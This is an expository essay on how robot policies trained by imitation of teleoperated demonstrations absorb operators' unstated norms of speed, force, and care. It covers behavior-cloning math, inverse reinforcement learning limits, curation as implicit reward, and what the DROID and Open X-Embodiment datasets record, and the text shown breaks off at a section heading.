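# Teleoperation Demonstrations as the Implicit Value Specification of Robot Policies

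## How robots learn from teleoperators and what it means to call the data a value specification

Many robots now learn to move by imitation. A person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) to perform a task, while software records the camera images and the robot's actions. Each recorded attempt is called a demonstration or episode. A neural network trains on thousands of these recordings until it produces similar movements by itself, and the trained network is called a policy. The recordings determine which tasks the policy learns, along with many details that nobody wrote down, such as how fast the arm travels, how hard the gripper squeezes and how close it passes to someone's hand.

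*RUMI* (2026), which introduces a handheld controller for robot grippers, shows the effect in a simulated packing task. Operators packed a fragile light bulb and a heavy transformer block into a box, and the simulator counted the bulb as broken above 10 newtons. In one condition, the controller's finger pads locked whenever the simulated gripper touched something, so operators felt the contact and could squeeze against it. They gripped the bulb with 5.66 newtons on average and the block with 22.82. A policy trained on those demonstrations gripped the bulb with 5.42 newtons and the block with 19.86. When the locking was switched off, operators judged their grip by eye and squeezed the bulb with 18.46 newtons. A policy trained on these new demonstrations broke the bulb in all 100 rollouts (runs of the trained policy).

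The training procedure made no reference to fragility. The gentle policy was gentle because its teachers had felt the bulb. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the contact cue, since operators without it also commanded the gripper's width instead of its force, but in both conditions the policy ended up near the grip its teachers used. The policy from the second set held the block with only 13.67 newtons and still packed it 99 times out of 100, compared with 97 for the policy with the firmer grip. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would not notice that the two policies handle the block differently.

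### What an episode contains

During teleoperation, a person moves a joystick, a tracked headset controller or a second robot arm, and the robot follows. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the recording as a stream of robot states joined to camera images, from which the network has to predict the robot's next actions. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026), a paper on a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, each time step contains an observation (several camera images and the robot's joint configuration) and an action (a command to the joints or the hand). A human annotator adds an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". Most of the robots in that paper run at 50 steps a second, so one minute of work yields 3,000 observation-action pairs.

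That list includes no force readings and no reasons for the movements. Potter points out that teleoperators often get no tactile feedback from the object, which puts them in the same position as the operators who crushed the bulb. He also names expense as the method's biggest drawback, because every hour of data needs a robot and a person to drive it. Research groups therefore share their data. Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot and 21 institutions, according to Kadam and Parsa's (2026) survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models*. DROID is a public set of roughly 75,000 teleoperated episodes.

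### The behavior-cloning objective

The standard way to train on such data is behavior cloning: the policy learns to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Modern policies predict a short run of future actions at once, called an action chunk. *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the objective in its usual form:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell_t)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell_t)\right]$$

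Here $D$ is the dataset, $o_t$ the observation at time $t$, $\ell_t$ the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ the recorded chunk of actions over a horizon $H$, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$. Training raises the probability that the policy assigns to what the person did.

If $p$ is the distribution of chunks that people in the data produced in a given situation, the expected log-probability equals $-\mathcal{H}(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p)$ depends only on the data, so training can improve only the second term, which measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. The policy with the best possible score therefore reproduces the operators' habits, including the bad ones, in their recorded proportions, and the score doesn't measure whether the bulb survived.

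Demonstrations record an operator's pace because actions follow one another at a fixed rate, so the distance between one target position and the next determines the speed. If one operator moves the hand 5 centimetres in a second and another moves it 20 centimetres along the same line, both produce a chunk of 50 targets, and the chunks differ only in their spacing. A network that correctly predicts the slow operator's chunk therefore also predicts the slow pace. When half the operators are slow, a perfectly fitted policy is slow half the time. A cruder policy may move at an intermediate speed, and Ai and colleagues warn that naive training on mixed data averages different strategies together.

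Demonstration data can capture force without a force sensor. When an operator commands the gripper to close to less than the object's width, the motor keeps pushing, and the difference between the commanded and actual widths determines how hard the gripper squeezes. The operators in *RUMI* who worked by eye set their grip this way.

### How a vision-language-action model is built

Most general-purpose robot policies are now vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build a VLA from a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text. Google made the first VLA, RT-2, in July 2023 by training such a network to output robot actions as text tokens. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's place in robotics to that of GPT-3, the language model that came out two years before ChatGPT.

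*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) kept the pretrained network as a backbone and added a separate set of weights for movements, called the action expert. The expert takes the backbone's internal activations as input and uses flow matching to generate a chunk of 50 actions. In training, software blends a recorded chunk with random noise, and the expert learns which direction leads from the blend back towards the recording. At run time, it starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps along the learned directions. The result is a sample from a distribution close to that of the recorded chunks. (Strictly, flow matching optimizes an approximate lower bound on the log-probability in the formula above.) In π0.7, released in April 2026, a backbone of 4 billion parameters feeds an expert of 860 million. The robot executes 15 or 25 of the 50 predicted actions before it switches to a new chunk,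 which is at most half a second of movement on robots that run at 50 steps per second.

This division of labour affects where a robot's manner of moving comes from. The web text behind the backbone includes many statements that glass breaks, but the action expert in π0 began from random weights, so it learned the speeds it produces from robot recordings. Facts about glass can affect how the gripper moves only if training connected the two, for instance because operators handled glasses more gently than tins. Kadam and Parsa report that for π0.5, an intermediate model in the same series, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success.

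### The contrast with chat models

Chat models also begin by imitating, but they imitate text and then go through a stage that most robot policies lack, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns a score $r$ from these choices, so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, where $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. The chat model then trains to produce answers that score highly.

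Comparing two successful attempts can show that the gentle one is better than the rough one, which a demonstration cannot show. Plain behavior cloning trains the robot to imitate every recorded action, so if every operator bangs the glass down, the data don't show that banging is worse. A rater who watched the trained robot could prefer the one attempt in which it happened to set the glass down softly.

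Some robotics groups have started to train policies on human feedback. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that learn from human feedback on physical rollouts and methods that learn directly from paired trajectories. It also explains why these methods are hard to adapt to robots. Each judgement takes robot time, and a robot exploring bad behavior can do physical harm, unlike a chatbot's draft. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) cites one attempt that tuned pick-and-place skills on human preferences. Nothing in robotics yet matches the scale on which chat models learn from such comparisons.

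### What follows imitation in late 2026

Leading robot models go through further training stages, most of which are also imitation. Black and colleagues already split training into a broad first phase and a second phase on curated, high-quality episodes. Kadam and Parsa, who reviewed 89 works up to October 2026, still call supervised fine-tuning on the target robot the default. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets customers upload their own data and fine-tune the company's latest models on it. The policy can therefore also learn the habits of a customer's own operators.

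Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving a score, is now used to train some of the most advanced robot policies. Amin and colleagues let π∗0.6 attempt tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, with an expert occasionally stepping in to correct it. The policy loses one point for every step, none for finishing successfully, and a large fixed number for failing. At 50 steps a second, folding a shirt 20 seconds sooner saves 1,000 points, even if the robot strains the seams. The reward therefore directly favors speed, but it accounts for care only where the human raters make it part of success, as in the espresso task, where spilling the coffee or dropping the filter holder counts as a critical mistake. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

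Even this stage relies on imitation. A second network estimates how much better each action turned out than expected, and the policy trains on all the episodes with a tag that marks actions as good or bad. At run time, the engineers set the tag to good. The policy still learns from movements that people or earlier policies produced. π0.7 similarly learns from demonstrations, failures and attempts by reinforcement-trained models, with speed and quality labels to tell them apart.

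Kadam and Parsa think reinforcement learning from deployment has only recently become practical at scale. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder takes the view that robot labs are about where language-model labs were around 2023, scaling up imitation, and that the research problem still open is making reinforcement learning work.

Robots increasingly learn by imitating people who are not teleoperators. Xiaomi (2026) pre-trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of data recorded with handheld grippers and no robot arm, then added over 7,200 hours of its own real-robot data in the second stage. Vedder reports that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra trained partly on teleoperation data and first-person human video. Robot training in late 2026 can still fairly be called "mostly imitation", as long as this isn't taken to mean "mostly teleoperation".

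### Norms, and why call them values

A norm is a regularity in how someone does a task, apart from whether they complete it, such as setting glasses down softly or pausing before every grasp. An implicit value specification is the set of norms that a policy learns from its training data and that no one wrote down as goals.

Demonstration data can be called a value specification because they take the place of a written goal. An engineer who writes a reward function has to decide how much longer a robot should take to avoid cracking a cup. A cloned policy also trades speed against breakage at some rate, and the operators and their equipment set that rate, whether or not anyone meant them to. The recordings are still poor evidence of what the operators value. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) observes that pace depends on the equipment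 and the operator, since driving a robot through an interface is slower than moving a gripper by hand, and novices hesitate where experienced operators do not. Someone who clears a table briskly at home may do the same job slowly in a headset, and that slowness reflects nobody's values. In any case, one recorded movement is consistent with many different values.

Speed, care and risk can all be measured, though each has its traps. Episode length is a poor measure of speed, since a longer route takes longer at the same pace. Moon and colleagues measure pace along the path instead. They add up small increments

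$$\Delta s = \sqrt{\|\Delta p\|^2 + \rho_r^2\,\theta^2 + \rho_g^2\,\Delta o^2}$$

in which $\Delta p$ is the hand's change of position, $\theta$ its rotation and $\Delta o$ the change in gripper opening; the constants $\rho_r$ (0.3 metres per radian) and $\rho_g$ (0.15 metres per unit of opening) convert everything to metres. Speed is then $v = ds/dt$. A pause adds time but no path, so hesitation shows up as slowness at a particular place. Successes per hour, the measure Amin and colleagues favor, mixes pace with reliability and cannot separate a quick, clumsy robot from a slow, dependable one.

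The natural measures of care are contact force and damage. The bulb experiment used both, with force in newtons and a threshold above which the bulb broke. Risk covers hazards the robot leaves in place, collisions, and the distance it keeps from people. Kadam and Parsa cite a navigation system, AsyncVLA, that reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85% of trials. The other 15% may include both trials where the robot hit someone and trials where it only got stuck. A study of risk has to count these separately because they are very different failures.

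### Three tests for curation

Developers can curate demonstrations by choosing which ones to collect, keep, weight, alter or label. Some of this takes little effort compared with building a reward function for gentleness. Three tests determine whether curation is an alignment lever, a dependable way of making a robot act as people want.

The policy has to learn the norm from the data. If a policy trained on slow demonstrations moves slowly, that is weak evidence, because the motors or the low-level controller may be limiting its speed. A convincing test is to train two policies by the same recipe on demonstrations that differ in the norm, and compare them. The bulb experiment comes close to this design, and the norm did carry over, though not fully. In the three cases where *RUMI* reports figures for both the policy and the operators, the policy's grip was between 4 and 14 percent weaker.

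Changing the data also has to change the norm predictably, without side effects the developer can't accept. Moon and colleagues trained a policy on only the fastest DROID episodes, which were 50 percent faster than the full set, but the policy ran only 7 percent faster than one trained on everything. Filtering can also remove useful examples. Black and colleagues argue that a policy trained only on high-quality episodes does not learn to recover from mistakes, because such episodes rarely contain any. By that reasoning, a robot trained on only the most careful demonstrations could act carefully but be unable to recover when something goes wrong.

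Finally, the change has to hold in situations absent from the data. This is the hardest test, and it matters most in a home, where a robot will keep encountering objects that no operator handled. *RUMI* evaluated its policies on the same two objects that the operators had packed. A policy that grips the bulb at 5.42 newtons may have learned something about fragile objects, or only a grip width for one round white shape on one simulated table. Either would score 94% on the bulb, so telling them apart would require testing the policy on a fragile object absent from the demonstrations, such as an egg or a wine glass.

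## What a demonstration can and cannot reveal about values

An operator's behavior can be as hard to interpret as that of the policy trained on it. An operator who reaches slowly for a glass may be trying to protect it, new to the job, or unable to judge depth in the headset. Researchers call the general problem of inferring goals from behavior inverse reinforcement learning.

### Working back from behavior to a reward

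Reinforcement learning searches for the behavior that earns the most reward under a given reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behavior, which it assumes is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem formally and identified degeneracy as its central difficulty, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behavior optimal. This set includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behavior equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives most clearly, but the person's actual reward function may be a different one.

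In a simple invented model, a slow operator assigns a penalty of $\lambda$ to each second and $\kappa v^2$ to the expected damage per metre at speed $v$. The total penalty for moving one metre is $\lambda/v + \kappa v^2$, which is lowest when $v^3 = \lambda/2\kappa$. An operator who moves at 0.1 m/s therefore reveals that $\lambda/\kappa$ is 0.002, but not whether both numbers are large or small. This ambiguity is harmless because multiplying both by the same positive constant changes no decision.

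If poor depth perception through the headset makes damage eight times as likely at any given speed, the operator's best speed halves, because the cube root of eight is two. An operator who would move at 0.2 m/s with a clear view now moves at 0.1 m/s. The recording looks the same as one from an operator who sees clearly but cares eight times as much about the glass.

Giving both operators a clear view would distinguish them, since only the first would speed up. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a general result of this kind. If demonstrators choose partly at random in a specified way, watching them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, determines the reward up to a constant.

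### Why behavior cannot separate wants from mistakes

Changing the environment helps only if the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions. A third operator might see clearly but wrongly believe that glass breaks eight times as easily as it does. This operator would move at 0.1 m/s with any equipment, just as the careful one does.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a person's behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function. The paper describes a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and the planner $p$, which includes the person's skills, biases and false beliefs, turns a reward into behavior. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because $p$ can be a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward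 it receives. More recordings do not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly.

The usual response to such a result is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a pair, and some absurd pairs are among the simplest by this measure. One consists of an operator who wants nothing and a planner that produces the slow reach regardless. Another gives the operator a reward of 1 for exactly the actions in the recording and 0 for anything else. Each needs little more than a description of the behavior, which any explanation has to contain.

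Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behavior unchanged and barely lengthens the program. So for each sensible account in which the operator tries to protect the glass, there is another, about as simple, in which the operator wants to smash it but picks the actions least likely to do so.

The theorem assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because program length depends on the language used. The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of how intricate human biases are. The sign-flipping result does not depend on that conjecture.

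Nobody who watches a teleoperator seriously believes that the operator is trying to smash the object and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake, and argue that these cannot come from observation alone. The recordings do not contain this information, but a developer can add some of it, for instance by asking operators why they slowed down or by assuming that they want the object to stay intact.

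### Whether an accidental habit counts as a value

Behavior cloning estimates $\pi$ directly, without separating behavior into a planner and a reward. The robot therefore learns to move at 0.1 m/s whether the operator was being careful, was hampered by the headset or held a false belief. Slowness caused by a headset reflects nobody's values, so it is fair to object that "value specification" is the wrong name for it. The word "specification" here describes the data's effect on the robot, which does not depend on why the operator was slow.

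The reason the operators moved slowly matters once someone wants to change the robot. If they were slow because of their headsets, doubling the robot's speed does little harm, provided its own sensing is good enough. If they were slow because glasses had tipped over at higher speeds, doubling the speed will tip glasses over again. The data support doubling the speed and leaving it unchanged equally well.

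Variation within the data gives some clues about why an operator moves slowly. An operator who slows down only near glasses is probably responding to the glasses, while one who moves slowly through empty space is probably struggling with the equipment. Both inferences rely on the assumption that operators have sensible reasons for what they do, which is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

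### Showing a task and doing it

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Showing versus Doing*, using simple grid games with 60 participants in each of two experiments. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, others for how well a partner watching their moves could identify it. For two of the goals, the direction of the final step could reveal which goal it was. Participants who were showing took the more revealing route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task.

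The second experiment used colored tiles, some of which were safe and some of which carried penalties. Participants who only had to do the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it wandered across several safe colors and looped back over them to signal that those colors were safe. The demonstrators revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but won about the same number of points. When Ho and colleagues fed both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, it recovered the true rewards better from the demonstrators' paths.

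A behavior-cloned policy would get much less out of such teaching, because it learns the movements and not what they are meant to convey. If a teleoperator exaggerates a pause before touching a glass to show that glass needs care, the robot learns to pause. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations carry special meaning only when actor and observer both understand that the actor is communicating. Training a network to predict the next action does not create that understanding. If the pause appears in every demonstration with a glass, the robot may still learn to be careful with glasses, but it may also learn to pause for longer than anyone would want in a kitchen.

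### What the operator could have done instead

How much a demonstration reveals also depends on the alternatives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. When each option is a robot trajectory $\xi$, the probability of choosing $\xi^*$ is

$$P(\xi^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi^*))}{\sum_{\xi\in\mathcal{C}}\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}$$

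where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In a comparison, the two options are on the screen. In a demonstration, the set is every trajectory the person could have produced, and the learner has to guess what those were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse inference about the reward.

Teleoperation makes an operator's values difficult to infer because the arm can limit the operator's choices. Suppose an operator moves at 0.1 m/s and is either careful, valuing this slow movement at 2 and a fast one at 0, or hasty, with the opposite values. If both speeds were available, a Boltzmann choice model with $\beta = 1$ gives a careful operator a 0.88 probability of choosing the slow movement and a hasty operator a 0.12 probability. An observer who began with even odds should now be 88% confident that the operator is careful.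 But if the arm could not follow the operator's hand at more than 0.1 m/s, either type of operator would produce the slow movement with certainty, and the odds should stay even. An observer who doesn't know about the limit will wrongly treat the slow movement as evidence of caution.

The formula also treats mistakes as random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that methods built on this assumption go wrong when people repeat the same mistake. A habit that comes from the equipment is a mistake of this kind.

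### When operators disagree

Suppose the gripper begins its final approach to an object at 0.1 m/s in 70% of demonstrations and at 0.3 m/s in the other 30%, and the camera images look the same in both groups. A policy that models the full distribution approaches slowly 70% of the time.

A policy that outputs one speed $v$ and trains on squared error minimizes

$$0.7\,(v-0.1)^2 + 0.3\,(v-0.3)^2$$

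The expected squared error is smallest at the average speed, $0.7\times0.1 + 0.3\times0.3 = 0.16$ m/s. It is 0.0084 there, compared with 0.012 for always moving at 0.1 m/s and 0.028 for always moving at 0.3 m/s. Training therefore favors a speed that no operator chose. With absolute error, the minimum is at the median, 0.1 m/s, and the faster group has no influence on the result. Averaging speeds may be harmless, but averaging paths often causes problems. If half the operators pass to the left of a glass and half to the right, the average path goes through it.

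Behavior cloning also gives slow operators extra weight, because it trains on time steps instead of whole demonstrations. At 50 steps a second, a 30-centimetre approach takes 150 steps at the slow speed and 50 at the fast one. The 70 slow demonstrations therefore contribute 10,500 steps and the 30 fast ones 1,500, so 87.5% of the training examples along that path are slow. The speed that minimizes squared error, averaged over the approach, drops from 0.16 to 0.125 m/s.

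Most current robot models are generative, so they can in principle represent both speeds, but in practice they may not. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that diffusion policies, close relatives of the flow-matching models described earlier, rarely produce clearly separate modes of behavior, and the ones they trained did not. They were not studying speed, so their result does not show which pace such a policy would settle on.

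A policy that does reproduce the 70/30 split can still do something no operator did, which is change speed partway through an approach. It draws a new chunk of actions several times during each approach. If it draws four times, each independent of its earlier speed, it changes speed in about 75% of approaches ($1 - 0.7^4 - 0.3^4$).

### Why filtering acts as a reward

A developer who dislikes the 70/30 split could delete the slow demonstrations and train on the others. This is still imitation, but it also pushes the policy towards a higher score on whatever test the developer used to select episodes. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that training on curated data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, for both language models and control policies.

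The derivation is short. Let $q$ be the distribution of episodes that the demonstrators produce, $\pi$ the distribution that the policy produces, and $R \ge 0$ the score that the filter gives an episode. As long as the policy only produces episodes that the demonstrators might also have produced, its expected score can be written as an average over their data:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[R\,\frac{\pi}{q}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[R\left(1+\log\frac{\pi}{q}\right)\right]$$

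The second step uses $x \ge 1 + \log x$, which holds for every positive $x$. On the right-hand side, only $\mathbb{E}_q[R\log\pi]$ depends on the policy. If $R$ is 1 for episodes the developer's filter kept and 0 for the rest, that term equals the share of episodes kept multiplied by their average log-probability. Behavior cloning on the kept episodes maximizes that average, so it raises a lower bound on the policy's expected score under the filter.

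The guarantee can be weak. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the two sides of the inequality are equal only at $x = 1$, and that the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the distribution that supplied the data. In the grasp example, with a filter that keeps only fast approaches, the true score and the bound both start at 0.3. A policy that always moves fast scores 1, but the bound guarantees only $0.3\,(1+\log(1/0.3)) = 0.66$. If only 1% of the demonstrations had been fast, the guarantee for the same policy would be 0.056.

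Long episodes loosen the bound further, because the ratio $\pi/q$ for an episode is the product of the ratios at each step. If the policy is 1% more likely than the demonstrators to take each recorded action, the ratio after 1,000 steps is about 21,000, while $1+\log(\pi/q)$ is about 11.

A loose bound does no harm if the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the true score, as in the fast-or-slow example. With graded scores, the policy that maximizes the bound may not maximize the true score. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that reward-weighted training fits the policy to the data distribution multiplied by the reward. If fast approaches score 1 and slow ones score 0.5, the weighted shares are 0.3 and 0.35, and the fitted policy moves fast only 46% of the time. Its average score rises from 0.65 to 0.73, but a policy that always moved fast would score 1.

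Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance weights, which give some of the kept episodes more influence than others. In the version that *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes, the weight is an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under a reference policy, limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. Qin and Springenberg report results competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms in continuous control.

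The derivation predicts that when a developer filters demonstrations to instill a norm, the policy moves towards the chosen score. Filtering doesn't directly improve any other quality, so if the fast operators also gripped harder, the policy trained on their episodes learns the harder grip too. And if none of the recorded episodes is gentle, a gentleness filter has nothing to keep. The experiments with filtered demonstrations, described later, test these predictions.

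### How small errors lead away from the data

These calculations describe what a policy does in situations like the recorded ones, but a trained policy does not stay in those situations. Each small error changes what the robot sees next, and an unfamiliar view makes another error more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps and, in the worst case, never recovers. A mistake at step $t$ then spoils the remaining $T-t$ steps, for an average total of about $\epsilon T^2/2$. If $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, an average of 50 steps are spoiled, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

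A robot's imitation error may grow faster than quadratically with the length of its task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some systems with continuous actions, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with task length, even when disturbances would die out if the learner did nothing. In the paper's simulations, a diffusion policy drifted less than simple cloning, and executing actions in chunks reduced the drift further. The paper also proves that simple cloning works well when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

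That last result adds a theoretical reason for Black and colleagues' warning against training only on high-quality episodes. A developer who keeps only the smooth, careful episodes may reduce the variation that prevents drift.

Lazzati and colleagues examined why executing actions in chunks helps. In a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, they found that an operator's action was easier to predict from the camera image taken ten steps earlier than from the current image, which suggests that the recordings contain human reaction delays. A policy that chose each action from an older image succeeded at least as often as one that executed whole chunks. This delay helps with imitation, but it may still be a poor norm for a robot near people, because a hand can enter the scene after the image was taken.

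### Right action, wrong cue

A policy can also predict the demonstrator's actions correctly while relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking very well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the car brakes. A second network that cannot see the dashboard learns to watch for pedestrians.

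The extra information helps a policy predict human driving but makes it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier simulated-driving experiment in which a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one without. When the policies drove, the one with past positions averaged 6.49 collisions and the other 3.38, although both figures varied widely between runs. In their own experiments, De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in simple control tasks and Atari games. The policies then needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed altogether.

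Pace is especially prone to this error because a robot's speed at one moment predicts its speed at the next very well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue is the previous action. A copycat robot keeps its current speed, so if it is moving fast, it may not slow down for the glass. Its actions would still match the recorded data nearly perfectly, since the operators' speed rarely changed from one step to the next.

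A policy can also learn to associate care with the wrong cue. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot arm that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The arm may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every training scene. Similarly, if the gentlest operator in a dataset worked at a table with a blue mat, a policy could learn to be gentle when it sees a blue mat.

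De Haan and colleagues address the problem by intervening, either by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by running candidate policies and measuring the reward they earn. Human preference data alone do not remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward models learned the wrong cues even when trained on large numbers of human comparisons.

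### Situations no demonstrator met

Some situations are missing from the recordings. The behavior-cloning objective is an average over recorded situations, so two policies that agree on all the recorded situations get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. If no operator worked with a toddler beside the table, a policy that would stop for the toddler gets the same score as one that would carry on.

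A reward function would in principle cover such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer learning a reward to imitating a policy when a system has to work in new environments. But many reward functions fit the recordings, and they imply different behavior around the toddler. Two operators could leave the same recording of a slow reach for a glass. One who moved slowly to avoid harm would want the robot to stop, while one who moved slowly because of a blurry headset has provided no information about children.

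## What the datasets record and how the demonstrators work

Developers can later work out why an operator moved slowly only if the recording contains some clue, such as who was controlling the robot or what the gripper touched. Two large public datasets, Open X-Embodiment and DROID, show what research groups have chosen to save. Companies now collect far more data, mostly out of public view, and much of what is known about their methods comes from reporters who interviewed the workers.

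### Open X-Embodiment

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 robotics labs and converted them to one file format. The paper describes no common test of quality, so each lab's data reflects its own standard for an acceptable episode. The experiments measured how often the trained models completed their tasks in 3,600 trials on six robots.

Some of the movements do not come from people. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) classifies earlier datasets by collection method. Fifteen percent of BridgeData V2, which is part of the pool, came from scripts, programs that move the arm through set motions. The pool also contains QT-Opt, a grasping dataset from robots that followed scripts and practiced by themselves. A policy trained on such episodes also imitates their pace and care, which reflect a programmer's choices or a robot's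 trial and error.

The conversion also affects what a policy can learn about speed. O'Neill and colleagues reduce every robot's commands to seven numbers, which describe the hand's position, its orientation and the gripper opening, or how fast these change. They then normalize each dataset separately. Suppose the hand's top speed is 0.1 m/s in one lab's data and 0.4 m/s in another's, and the software scales each dataset by its own maximum. Both top speeds become 1 in the network's training data. When the policy runs on the slow lab's robot, software converts the 1 back to 0.1 m/s. A conversion constant outside the network would then partly set the robot's speed, and a developer could change that constant without altering the demonstrations.

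### How DROID's collectors worked

Khazatsky and colleagues controlled DROID's collection from the start, giving 13 institutions the same setup: a Franka robot arm with a two-finger gripper, three stereo cameras and the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset. Over 12 months, 50 collectors produced 76,000 successful episodes in 564 scenes, totaling 350 hours. The average episode therefore lasts just under 17 seconds, or about 250 steps at 15 steps per second. The paper lists all 50 collectors as authors, so DROID records the habits of a research community, and many of the collectors knew what the data were for.

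A session begins when a collector wheels the robot to a new place. The protocol encourages scenes with many objects, several interesting tasks and some clutter. The collector positions and calibrates the cameras, then enters every task that the scene allows. Before each episode, the software picks one of these tasks at random, which stops collectors from repeating the easy ones. It also occasionally prompts the collector to change the scene or setup, such as by dimming the lights, moving a camera or adding an object. After the attempt, the collector marks whether it succeeded. Collectors typically record up to 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes of data, in a scene before moving on. Crowd workers later write up to three instructions for each episode.

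The collectors marked about 16,000 attempts, 17 percent of the total, as unsuccessful. Khazatsky and colleagues released these recordings but left them out of their own training runs. Training a policy in the same way would exclude an attempt that ends when a glass breaks. However, an attempt in which the gripper knocks a glass that wobbles but stays upright may still be marked successful and used for training just as a clean one would be.

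According to an appendix to the DROID paper, each episode contains three video streams, the position and velocity of the robot's joints, hand and gripper, and metadata. The metadata include the instructions, the camera calibration, the building, the type of scene and an ID for the collector. The appendix lists no field for contact force, damage, near misses or people nearby. The videos may show a dented box or a passer-by, but someone would have to find and label those moments. DROID also saves the commands sent to the robot, so a researcher could partly estimate grip strength from the difference between the commanded and actual gripper positions.

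People probably appear in the images less often than they were present in the rooms. The protocol was meant partly to prevent common mistakes, and one of the paper's examples is a teleoperator appearing in the camera's view. Keeping the operator out of view makes sense for a robot that will later work without one, but it removes the images most likely to show a person close to a moving arm, so a policy can hardly learn from them how much room to leave people.

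Researchers could use the collector ID to study norms by checking whether one person consistently moves faster than another on similar tasks, and then whether a policy trained on that person's episodes also moves faster. Khazatsky and colleagues analyze the variety of tasks, objects, scenes, camera views and places where the gripper closes, but they do not use the ID this way.

The DROID paper makes one observation about manner, that policies trained with DROID moved more smoothly and precisely than policies trained with Open X-Embodiment. It gives no measurement of smoothness, and the DROID policies also succeeded more often, by 22 percentage points in familiar settings. A robot that has learned a task better will hesitate less regardless of its demonstrators' style, so the smoother motion may only reflect better learning.

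### People who demonstrate for a living

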